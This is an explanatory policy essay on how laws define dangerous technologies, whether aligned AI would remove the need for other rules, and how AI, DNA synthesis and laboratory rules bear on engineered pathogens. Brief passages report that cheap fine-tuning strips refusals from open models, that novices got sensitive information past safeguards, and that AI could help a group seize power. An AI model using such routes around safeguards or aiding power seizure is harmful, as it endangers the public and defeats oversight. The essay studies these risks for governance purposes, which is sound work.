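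Danger can come from how a company develops and uses its models. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before it releases anything. It may protect its research secrets badly, ignore its own safety staff or run many models together. Rules attached to one finished model may not cover any of this, but an inspector responsible for the whole company could examine it.

The argument is persuasive for frontier AI as long as the frontier stays expensive, but even then it has two weaknesses. A revenue threshold misses a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing, so spending is the better measure. And no company threshold covers the people who download a model after its developer has released the weights. If a model near the frontier is available to everyone, some of the danger comes from users who spend almost nothing.

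Company thresholds suit technologies that are expensive to make dangerous, so they would fail almost completely for biology. A rule for organisations with large budgets would cover pharmaceutical companies, which already have safety departments, but miss small groups like the five pathogen-makers in Bostrom's example.

The table gives a rough verdict on each of the five methods, assuming a competent drafter and a rule against catastrophic harm. Several of the verdicts would change with the technology.

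| Method | Avoids over-inclusion | Avoids under-inclusion | Precise | Understandable | Practicable | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
| Numerical threshold | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Good | Poor |
| General purpose criterion | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Poor | Good |
| Standard of danger | Mixed | Good | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Good |
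| Actor threshold | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Good | Good | Mixed |

No row is good throughout, and the methods that are easiest to apply tend to be the ones that age.

### When should a law name the technology?

Wang and colleagues favor technology-neutral rules, partly because a rule about a named technique encourages people to switch to another. They cite European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA, a way of splicing in chosen genes. Seed producers turned instead to radiation and chemicals, which cause random mutations, and picked out the useful plants. The resulting crops may be no safer than those the law targeted. Breeders had used radiation for decades before anyone could splice genes, but the law gave them a reason to prefer radiation.

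Wang and colleagues' second reason is specific to general-purpose AI. One model can write a children's story, screen job applicants and help with a legal brief, and each use carries different risks. These uses share little beyond technical facts such as the model's size, so a rule for the model covers many uses but has little substance. They would rather regulate individual uses, such as hiring or legal advice.

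This works well for discrimination in hiring, where a victim can complain and a court can order compensation. It works much less well when the harm is a pandemic. Wang and colleagues recognise this and accept technology-specific rules under three conditions:

1. A technology-neutral rule is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the technology's existence or the way somebody has configured it.
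3. The benefits of the specific rule outweigh its harms.

Nuclear power is an example of the first condition. A meltdown does lasting damage, so waiting to penalise the outcome makes little sense, and regulators instead control the fuel and the plant. AI-generated sexual images of real people may meet the second condition. The harm happens instantly, cheaply and on a large scale, which might justify requiring filters in image generators. Facial recognition may meet the third. Supporters of bans think its threat to privacy and the wrongful arrests it leads to outweigh its usefulness.

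Mirror life would probably meet all three conditions. A neutral rule about outcomes could not help once a mirror bacterium had spread, the danger comes from the organism itself, and society would lose little from a ban. The evidence for the danger is indirect, but the second condition requires only that the danger be plausible.

Cars with poor brakes would not meet the first condition. Liability and general product-safety law can deal with them without special rules, although many countries have such rules anyway.

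Frontier AI is the disputed case. A disclosure rule like California's meets the third condition fairly easily because it costs developers little. Experts still disagree about whether the risk is plausible enough, and whether it comes from the model or from the person who misuses it. Wang and colleagues treat catastrophic misuse and loss of control as reasons for specific rules, although they generally prefer neutral ones.

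The word "demonstrably" in the first condition is a problem. For ordinary harms, we would naturally show that a neutral rule doesn't work by trying it and watching it fail, but we shouldn't test a rule that way when the harm is an engineered pandemic. The condition is reasonable only if a good argument counts as a demonstration, such as the argument that no laboratory could pay for the damage.

Whether a law names a technology is a separate question from whether it sets an exact rule or a flexible standard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that over- and under-inclusion come from exact rules more than from naming a technology. A technology-neutral noise limit in decibels also has an exact cutoff. Technology-specific laws have this problem more often because their drafters like to use technical numbers, but a drafter could name a technology and attach a flexible standard to it,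 such as a duty to keep frontier models reasonably secure.

### Combining the methods

Most of the laws above already combine methods, which accounts for much of their effectiveness. The chemical convention uses purpose to decide what is banned and a list to decide what must be routinely declared and inspected. The ban can be broad because it doesn't restrict chemists with peaceful purposes. Since it also covers unlisted chemicals, a gap in the list exempts a chemical only from routine declaration and inspection. A law on engineered pathogens could copy this division by banning their creation for harmful purposes and requiring permits for a list of experiments, whatever the scientist intends.

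Drafters can also combine several tests in one definition, joining them with "and" or "or". Schuett's facial recognition rule uses "and", so a system must both have the named purpose and use the named technique. Each condition added this way narrows the rule, which then covers fewer harmless systems but may also miss more dangerous ones. China's draft uses "or", so each added test widens the rule. A mixture-of-experts model that doesn't meet the compute test can still be covered under the parameter test, but a harmless model can also be covered if it meets any one of the three tests.

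California uses "and" for its heaviest duties, which apply only to developers with both a large training run and a large revenue, because of concern about burdening small companies. For a technology that could kill millions in its first accident, "or" is usually the safer choice, provided that the consequence of being covered is mild. Sending an unnecessary notice takes a developer an afternoon, while having to stop work unnecessarily may destroy the company.

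A law could therefore use different methods for different consequences. It can use a crude numerical threshold to determine who must notify a regulator, since mistakes at that stage do little harm. The regulator can then use judgement, under a more general standard of danger, to decide which of the reported projects need inspections or a permit. Criminal penalties need either an exact definition or proof of a harmful purpose, because otherwise people can't know in advance what counts as a crime. The EU's AI Act roughly follows the first two steps, although the duties at the second step are lighter than a permit requirement.

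Drafters can also change the mixture over time. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators of frontier AI begin mostly with high-level principles, watch closely how developers carry them out, and write more specific rules as they learn. Their advice is about what developers must do, not who the law covers, but the same reasoning applies to coverage, because a regulator that knows little about a new technology will probably choose the wrong numerical threshold.

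Schuett and colleagues openly state the assumptions behind their advice, including that developers know more than officials about how to make their systems safe, and that developers' incentives differ from the public's. This is why they attach so much importance to building up regulators' expertise quickly. If a regulator has no engineers, the company gets to decide what a vague principle means. In that situation a crude list or number may protect people better, even if everyone knows that it will be out of date in two years.

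## If one powerful technology were made safe, would the others still need rules?

Making one dangerous technology safe would almost never remove the danger from the others. A reactor that could not melt down, for example, would not protect anyone from engineered viruses. AI is the usual candidate for an exception, because a capable enough system might invent defences against the other technologies and help governments control them. If safe AI did remove those dangers, legislators could skip most of the work of defining dangerous technologies.

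MacAskill and Moorhouse reject an "all or nothing" view that is common among people who expect AI far smarter than humans, though there is a serious argument for it. On this view, everything depends on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If developers fail, AI permanently takes control from humanity, and if they succeed, people use the AI to solve their other problems. The view implies that even a government worried about pathogens or nuclear war should put nearly all its effort into AI.

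### Why safe AI might be enough

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is about AI that far outperforms the best human minds in almost every field. He argued that such an AI, if well aligned, would virtually eliminate the danger from asteroids, super-volcanoes and natural pandemics, or at least stop them from threatening the whole species, for instance by helping people settle in space. He thought it would also reduce the danger from human inventions, because it would make fewer mistakes than people and more often recognise when a new technology needed precautions.

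Bostrom therefore wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. Superintelligence could make nanotechnology safer, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

The order in which the technologies arrive matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives. Suppose also that nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance if people manage it alone, but almost none if an aligned superintelligence helps. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has about an 80 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent.

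This result assumes that the danger from AI stays the same however long people have to prepare. If researchers used the extra years to cut that danger to 10 percent, the chance with nanotechnology first would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, and the advantage of having AI first would disappear.

Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks helps with this trade-off. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous situation and grows with the time spent there. The risk of nuclear war is an example, since every year with large arsenals adds to it. A step risk comes from a one-time transition, such as building the first superintelligence. Going through the transition faster doesn't make it safer, and may well make it more dangerous.

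Suppose that waiting 20 years would cut the step risk of AI from 20 to 15 percent. Going ahead at once gives an 80 percent chance of survival. If all the state risks together come to 0.1 percent a year, waiting raises that chance to about 83 percent (0.999^20 × 0.85). If they come to 1 percent a year, waiting lowers it to about 70 percent. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged today's state risks to be low relative to the step risk from AI, which was a big part of why he thought rapid progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

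So even on Bostrom's view, rules for other technologies are useful until AI is made safe. Good rules on pathogens and nuclear weapons keep the yearly risk from both low, and the lower that risk is, the more time AI developers can justify spending on alignment.

The argument also assumes that humanity goes through the transition only once. If a careful company builds a safe superintelligence, a careless one might build an unsafe one a year later. The danger from AI would then continue, like the danger from nuclear arsenals, until somebody could stop careless developers.

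### Does alignment only delay the problem?

In *Handling destructive technology* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that solving "AI control", roughly what people now call alignment, only delays the need for global coordination. He still thought the problem was well worth solving.

Christiano considered whether the world would learn to coordinate well enough to stop people from using destructive technologies. If it learned this before dangerous AI was possible, nobody would build dangerous AI, so it wouldn't matter whether researchers had solved alignment. If it never learned, some later technology would cause a catastrophe even if AI didn't. So solving alignment would change the outcome only if it gave the world extra time and the world used that time to learn to coordinate.

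In an online exchange with a critic, Christiano turned this into a rough model. Let P₁ be the probability that the world learns to coordinate before AI becomes dangerous, and P₂ the probability that it does so before the next destructive technology after AI. Then

value of solving alignment = 1 − P₁ if AI is the last such technology,

value of solving alignment = P₂ − P₁ if another one follows.

Suppose that, once alignment is solved, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent without later dangers and 55 percent with them. The value of solving alignment is then 0.9 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. Later dangers halve that value, but it is still large.

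Christiano thought that later dangers would at most halve it. This implies that if the world has not learned to coordinate by the time AI arrives, it has at least an even chance of doing so before the next destructive technology. The critic found that figure "really high", because Christiano's essay argued only that AI might help coordination as much as it helped destruction. The history of nuclear weapons also suggests that an even chance may be optimistic. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after Hiroshima, and more than 50 years later four nuclear-armed states are still outside it.

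The coordination Christiano had in mind goes well beyond existing treaties. To show that such coordination was possible, he asked people to imagine an agency with sole access to all technology invented after 1950. It would control powerful computers, chip factories and advanced chemical plants. It would not need to watch everyone, because only large groups could build a rival industry in secret.

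Several readers called this a nightmare, and one asked how people could ever remove such an agency from power. Christiano answered that he was describing something the world could do and wasn't recommending it. He pointed out that governments already control nuclear weapons in a similar way. He doubted that such an agency could stay stable without progress on aligning AI. If he is right, aligned AI may help make strong global rules workable.

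Stephen Casper, in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* (2022), looked more closely at what would end the danger from "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He considered whatever group of people, companies, governments or AI systems ends up controlling it, and listed five things that the group would need:

- **Exclusivity:** it keeps out anyone who would use the technology to cause havoc.
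- **Benevolence:** it aims for a good and lasting future and isn't pursuing selfish or short-term goals.
- **Stability:** nobody overthrows it, and it doesn't become corrupt.
- **Alignment:** its own AI systems don't cause disasters.
- **Resilience:** it can respond to disasters and survive them.

Alignment research directly provides only one of these. Casper expected exclusivity to be difficult because competitors copy each other quickly. In 2022, for example, several companies released similar image and video generators within about eight months. Stability also looks difficult if the group has to last indefinitely. According to Casper, the longest-lived government in history was the Republic of Venice, which lasted about 1,100 years and changed a lot during that time.

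Casper concluded that ending the danger would largely be a problem of governing AI. Christiano objected in the comments that it was a problem of governance in general. He argued that if technology keeps making destruction easier, the world will need some way to prevent it, which might not involve AI at all. After alignment is solved, an unknown amount of time will pass before the next thing goes wrong, and politics could change a great deal in that time.

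Casper replied that many useful measures are specific to AI, such as auditing models, influencing the supply of computer chips and giving governments the power to respond quickly when a company does something risky. But he declined to say whether the problem was mostly about AI or mostly about governance in general, and so conceded part of Christiano's point.

Casper and Christiano agreed that alignment would not be enough, but their disagreement affects which laws a government should write next. If Casper was right, the priority would be strict control over who can build and use powerful AI, because that would also limit what people could do with other technologies. But this control would not help against weapons that people can make without AI. American scientists built the atomic bomb before AI systems existed, and the Soviet Union ran its secret biological weapons programme without them.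 Christiano's position seems stronger for such weapons.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Some of the disagreement about whether safe AI would be enough comes from the word "safe", which can mean at least three things:

- **The AI does what its user wants.** This is close to the technical meaning of alignment. It rules out an AI that secretly pursues its own goals, but says nothing about the user's goals. The discussion under Casper's post includes the obvious counterexample, a terrorist with a powerful AI that is well aligned with the terrorist's aims.
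- **The AI refuses harmful uses.** It would turn the terrorist away. Somebody has to decide what counts as harmful, and every sufficiently powerful system has to refuse.
- **The AI leaves society able to handle what follows.** Its inventions and advice don't arrive faster than governments can deal with them, and they don't make some other technology unmanageable.

Only an AI that is safe in all three ways could plausibly replace rules on other technologies. Most alignment research aims to make AI obey instructions or refuse harmful requests. Whether society can handle the consequences depends on much more than the AI, including how many companies have similar systems and how quickly a health ministry can act.

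In a 2025 talk, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that an aligned AI system could still give people the knowledge to cause a catastrophe. He saw the basic danger of superintelligence as the power it confers, whether people or machines use it. Even a person in full control of such a system, he said, could use it to develop a weapon. Many people think AI will never escape human control, and Nielsen thought those who dismiss the risk of extinction for that reason were mistaken.

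Nielsen's example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence for help with a pandemic virus. Developers can train a model to refuse, but armies, open-source programmers and people who value knowledge for its own sake would disagree about which knowledge is dangerous. Refusals are also easy to remove from a model that anyone can download. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an open model much more helpful with dangerous pathogens.

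Nielsen also doubted that researchers could get the beneficial knowledge without the dangerous kind. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped people build nuclear weapons. A refusal policy in the 1920s could not have separated the safe knowledge from the dangerous, because nobody knew yet which equations would lead to a bomb.

He also argued that alignment work might make matters worse. Customers prefer AI that does what they ask, so alignment makes AI easier to sell and speeds up its development. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to fund alignment, but much less reason to fund efforts to prevent the spread of dangerous technologies. This argument seems right about making AI follow instructions, but it is weaker for making AI refuse requests, because refusals sometimes annoy paying customers.

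One reader replied that developers could give AI a more demanding principle, such as not developing any technology that human institutions can't keep up with. The reader pointed out that people have often seen dangers early. Physicists thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and biologists have warned about mirror life before anyone has made it. A superintelligence should be at least as good at foreseeing dangers.

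An AI with that principle would be nearly safe in the third sense. But the mousepox experiment shows that competent scientists can miss a danger until they see the result, and an AI that depends on the same experiments might miss it too. Every powerful system would also need the principle, including those built by companies and governments that would rather not have it. Getting all of them to adopt it would require a rule, probably an international one.

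Another reader thought that improving institutions would only buy time, whereas an aligned superintelligence could protect people far more reliably than any institution. Someone else answered that such an AI would have to replace existing governments, which would resist. The AI could instead leave governments in place and only advise them, but then it would depend on them to act on the advice.

### A century of progress in ten years

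MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly object to the timing. Even if aligned superintelligence could solve every other problem, some of the problems may come first.

They estimate that once AI matches humans at research, the world will probably see a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They base this on a standard type of economic model:

rate of technological progress ∝ S^0.75 × A^(−2.4),

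where S is total research effort and A is the level of technology already reached. The exponent 0.75 reflects wasted effort when many people work at once, so multiplying the researchers by 100 speeds up progress only about 30 times. The negative exponent reflects how ideas get harder to find. Each time the level of technology doubles, the same research effort produces progress at about a fifth of the previous rate.

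In this model, research effort has to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, which would increase it by only about half in that time. AI research effort could grow far faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that AI models were becoming about ten times more efficient each year and that the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of equally capable AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. Their conservative scenario assumes growth of only fivefold a year, which over ten years is still almost ten million-fold, thousands of times more than the model requires.

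The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- AI can do nearly all the thinking involved in research. The ten years begin when this happens.
- Countries and companies don't agree to slow down.
- Laboratory work, clinical trials and equipment don't hold research back too much. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the growth they require to 10,000-fold.

They give roughly even odds that AI will improve itself in an accelerating loop, and they leave that possibility out of the conservative scenario.

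The assumption about laboratory work is the weakest, because even ten million AI researchers can't make a mouse grow up faster. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different model in which extra researchers run out of useful things to do much sooner. In that model, ten million times more research effort makes progress only about 13 times faster than today, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They accept that the case is no longer clear under this model.

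The estimate is also an average across fields. Mathematics and computer simulation could advance much faster than drug development, which may be bad for safety if people can design a weapon on a computer but have to test the remedy in patients.

The ten years start only when AI can do nearly all research, so it also matters how soon that happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the longest machine-learning tasks that leading models can generally complete. By early 2025, the length of those tasks had been doubling about every seven months. If the trend continued, within three to six years AI would be able to automate many tasks that take an expert up to a month.

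Tests of AI's research ability set well-defined tasks and give quick feedback, whereas researchers have to choose what to study, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. Good test results therefore don't show that AI can run a research programme. The main lesson for legislators is that the pace of research could change within one or two terms of office.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Cuban missile crisis to show how a tenfold speed-up would affect decisions. The crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

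### What can wait, and what can't

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned AI could take over some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a company gains little by hiring more chemists to search for drugs by hand. They also expect nanotechnology to come late in the period of rapid progress, so they see limited value in preparing for it now, beyond having a few people who understand it. By this reasoning, a government could leave detailed rules on atomically precise manufacturing until later.

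Other dangers are likely to come before superintelligence. An AI of intermediate ability could help a group seize a government or a leading AI company. The group would then control any superintelligence that came afterwards, and nobody else could ask it to restore the old constitution. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise earlier than a takeover by AI alone, because an AI could surely take power more easily with the help of powerful humans.

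Engineered pathogens are probably another early danger, since someone could release one before any superintelligence existed to design a cure.

Some solutions also work only if governments start early. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and a much cleverer adviser may not shorten that much, because ministers still have to meet and parliaments still have to vote. In 2020 the American drug regulator met to consider the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after its maker announced the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one reason may have been a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times faster, a month's delay would hold up as much progress as a ten-month delay does now.

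Bargains about power may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might accept, since most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of getting all of them. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign. Decisions made today can also last a long time. The last big space treaty has stayed nearly unchanged for almost 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space around 2027. Countries are also settling norms on autonomous weapons now.

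Governments could prepare in ways that would help with many dangers at once. Officials could get permission to use advanced AI on sensitive work, which security and procurement rules often prevent. Companies and governments could agree on what would count as the start of very rapid progress, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Developers could also decide in advance how an AI should respond if a president ordered it to do something that might violate the constitution.

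### What aligned AI could do about the other technologies

People who think safe AI is enough can reply that AI would improve rules as well as inventions. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several examples of this, although they use them to argue for early preparation.

AI could help with arms control. Rival governments often can't reach a deal because each would have to reveal secrets to show it was complying. They could send AI negotiators that exchange the secrets, work out an agreement, report only its terms and then delete everything else. Something similar might help with biological weapons, where governments have never agreed on inspections. An AI inspector could examine a military laboratory and report only whether it had found a breach. But both governments would have to be able to check the inspector's software before they could be sure of trusting it.

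AI could also design better vaccines, detect outbreaks sooner and find flaws in the software that runs power stations. A well-informed official could use it to find gaps in a proposed rule. These benefits could start before superintelligence, which weakens the objection about timing. If defensive AI arrives before the most dangerous uses of AI, the early period may be less dangerous than it looks.

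But somebody still has to put the defences in place. Suppose an aligned AI designs an excellent program for checking orders of synthetic DNA against known pathogens. If nine suppliers install it and the tenth doesn't want the expense, a terrorist can order from the tenth. Only a law can make the tenth supplier use the program. An AI could be given the power to force suppliers to comply, but then it would be the regulator, and its instructions would be the rules.

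A government may also ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians already choose many of their advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, even though impartial experts are available. A government could easily pass over a superintelligent adviser too, if it recommended giving up a profitable or militarily useful technology.

### How much would one safe technology help?

A simple calculation shows when making one technology safe would be enough. Suppose that there are five dangerous technologies, that each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and that the chances are independent. These numbers are purely for illustration. The chance of getting through 50 years without a catastrophe is

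(1 − p)^(n × 50),

where p is the yearly risk from each technology and n is the number of dangerous technologies. With five technologies at 1 percent each, this is 0.99^250, or about 8 percent.

| Case | Dangerous technologies | Yearly risk from each | Chance of avoiding catastrophe for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five remain dangerous | 5 | 1% | 8% |
| One becomes safe and doesn't affect the others | 4 | 1% | 13% |
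| One becomes safe and halves the other risks | 4 | 0.5% | 37% |
| One becomes safe and doubles the other risks | 4 | 2% | 2% |

Making one of five dangerous technologies safe helps little by itself, and its effect on the other four matters much more. If the safe technology raises each of the other risks by more than about a quarter, from 1 percent to over 1.25 percent, the world is worse off than when all five were dangerous. For a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the safe technology would have to cut each of the other risks by about 95 percent. The superintelligence Bostrom describes might do that, but a merely obedient AI almost certainly wouldn't.

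Timing also matters. Suppose the safe technology completely removes the other four risks, but only after 20 years. If each of the four carries a 1 percent risk per year until then, the chance of surviving those 20 years is 0.99^80, or about 45 percent, and the overall chance of survival can't be higher than that. Rules on the other four technologies would be most valuable during this period.

The 1 percent figures are high, and lower ones make catastrophe less likely. At 0.1 percent a year for each technology, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 78 percent with five dangerous technologies and 82 percent with four. The risks also aren't fully independent, since a war could lead to the use of several weapons at once.

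A single AI could also reduce some dangers while increasing others. Suppose safe AI halves the yearly risk from three of the remaining technologies but quadruples the risk from the fourth, say engineered pathogens. The chance of getting through 50 years then falls from the original 8 percent to about 6 percent. If rules eliminated the danger from pathogens, the chance would rise to 47 percent.

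## Where should rules apply when one technology makes another more dangerous?

An AI system can make engineered pathogens more dangerous by giving people knowledge or designs they couldn't have produced alone. Legislators who want to prevent this have to decide whether to regulate the AI, the biology or something in between. The process has roughly five steps: somebody gets advice from a general AI model, designs an organism with specialised software, orders DNA, makes the organism in a laboratory and releases it.

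### Which rules cover the five steps

| Step | United States | European Union | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI model | State laws on frontier AI | AI Act | Models that anyone can download |
| Biological design tool | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Nearly all of them |
| DNA order | Conditions on federal funding | A proposed law | Private buyers in the US; most buyers in the EU |
| Laboratory | Funding conditions; registration for listed pathogens | Workplace and containment rules | Private American work on unlisted organisms |
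| Release | Criminal law | National criminal laws | Too late to prevent harm |

General models have the most rules on paper, mainly duties to test, document and report. California's law covers expert-level help with biological weapons. Developers can sign a code of practice to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and the code includes such weapons among the risks they must assess.

Biological design tools are AI models trained on DNA or protein data. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics. The strictest AI laws apply to models with broad uses, so they mostly don't cover these tools. The AI Act also exempts models developed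 solely for scientific research.

European laboratory rules cover more than American ones. EU directives require employers to contain dangerous biological agents and to notify the authorities before work with genetically modified microbes begins, regardless of who funds it. The American conditions on pathogen research apply mainly to federally funded institutions, although laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens must register regardless of funding. However, the European directives are designed to protect workers and the environment from accidents, and they rely on laboratories to report their own work, which a terrorist would not do.

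Using a biological weapon is a serious crime in the United States and throughout the EU. The same laws cover making one, so police can sometimes act before a release. But they have to know about it first, and a small laboratory is hard to notice.

### The lower threshold for biological models

The United States briefly had a federal rule for biological design tools. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order didn't require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

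The lower figure would have made a real difference. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so its training compute was roughly

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

This is about 22 times the biological threshold but only about a fiftieth of the general one. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump rescinded the order.

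No federal threshold for biological models has replaced it. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for the government to evaluate frontier models for biological risks. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration's July 2026 policy on pathogen research also asks for monitoring of dangers from AI. The binding federal rules now apply to research grants and DNA orders.

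A longer-lasting part of Biden's order led to the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which asked DNA suppliers to check the orders they receive. The framework stayed in place, under revision, until November 2026.

Even the 10^23 compute threshold may have been a poor choice. Hindustan Times notes that in biology a fairly small model can be very capable if it is trained on good enough data. A compute threshold would therefore miss some dangerous tools while covering harmless ones, such as a large model for designing industrial enzymes.

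### How much does AI help?

The case for regulating AI models depends partly on how much they help untrained people. Researchers call this help "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. The results differ greatly between tasks done on a computer and work done in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced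 them.

Of the 77 people with AI, four completed the three core tasks. Of the 76 without it, five did.

The trial doesn't rule out that AI helps. So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. The trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the pooled estimate makes a very large effect from those models look unlikely.

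The effect was much larger for tasks done on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. Nearly 90 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Only ten people took the written tests, alternating between working with AI and without it.

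Much smaller trials give mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift, a ten-person pilot whose results slightly favoured AI, and a planning trial in which people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the control group. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the developer Reflection published a trial comparing its own model with a Chinese one, Kimi K3. Participants had to write a plan for a hypothetical project, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. The trial had no group restricted to the internet, so it can't show how much either model helped.

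| Study | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Anthropic, laboratory | 8 | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, planning | Small trial | Written plans | 2.53 times the control group's score with Opus 4 |
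| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 | Written plans | No significant difference between two models |

One explanation for the gap between results on computers and in laboratories is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, better chatbots will help novices only a little.

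Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice in their tests. Poor advice may therefore have been part of what held novices back in 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. However, accurate advice does not show that novices can complete the experiments, and a new laboratory trial with people would be much better evidence.

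Human users also seem to have limited the AI's performance at times. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of practical virology questions, experts averaged 22 percent and novices with AI 28 percent, while the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 percent. Novices often didn't know what to ask or which answer to trust.

Automation could remove some of that difficulty. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into DNA experiments. People still built the laboratory, stocked it and fixed some of its failures, and Turner points out that the work did not test whether novices could do anything dangerous with it. But if such laboratories start taking outside customers, somebody should check who they are. No general rule in American or European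 law requires this.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists rarely make long pieces of DNA themselves. They send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. Suppliers that screen orders compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins before shipping, and verify that the customer is a real person or organisation with a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks wrong, staff investigate and may refuse the order or report it.

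Nucleic acid screening began voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA and showed that a genetic sequence could be enough to recreate a virus. Private groups wrote screening software over the next few years, and in 2009 several leading suppliers formed a consortium whose members agreed to use the software, though other suppliers never joined.

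On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening a condition of federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises the new policy, called NSTM-6:

- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Certified suppliers must screen orders with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
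- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It is stricter than the 2024 framework, which largely let suppliers vouch for themselves, but it has the usual weakness of American rules on pathogens, which is that a private company or individual without federal funding can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. The new requirements also don't cover benchtop machines already in use, as the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall told *Science* (summarised in Chinese in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). NIST may not get enough money for all the testing it is expected to do.

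Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to private buyers, but neither had passed by early December. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law covering every supplier and manufacturer that sells in the United States.

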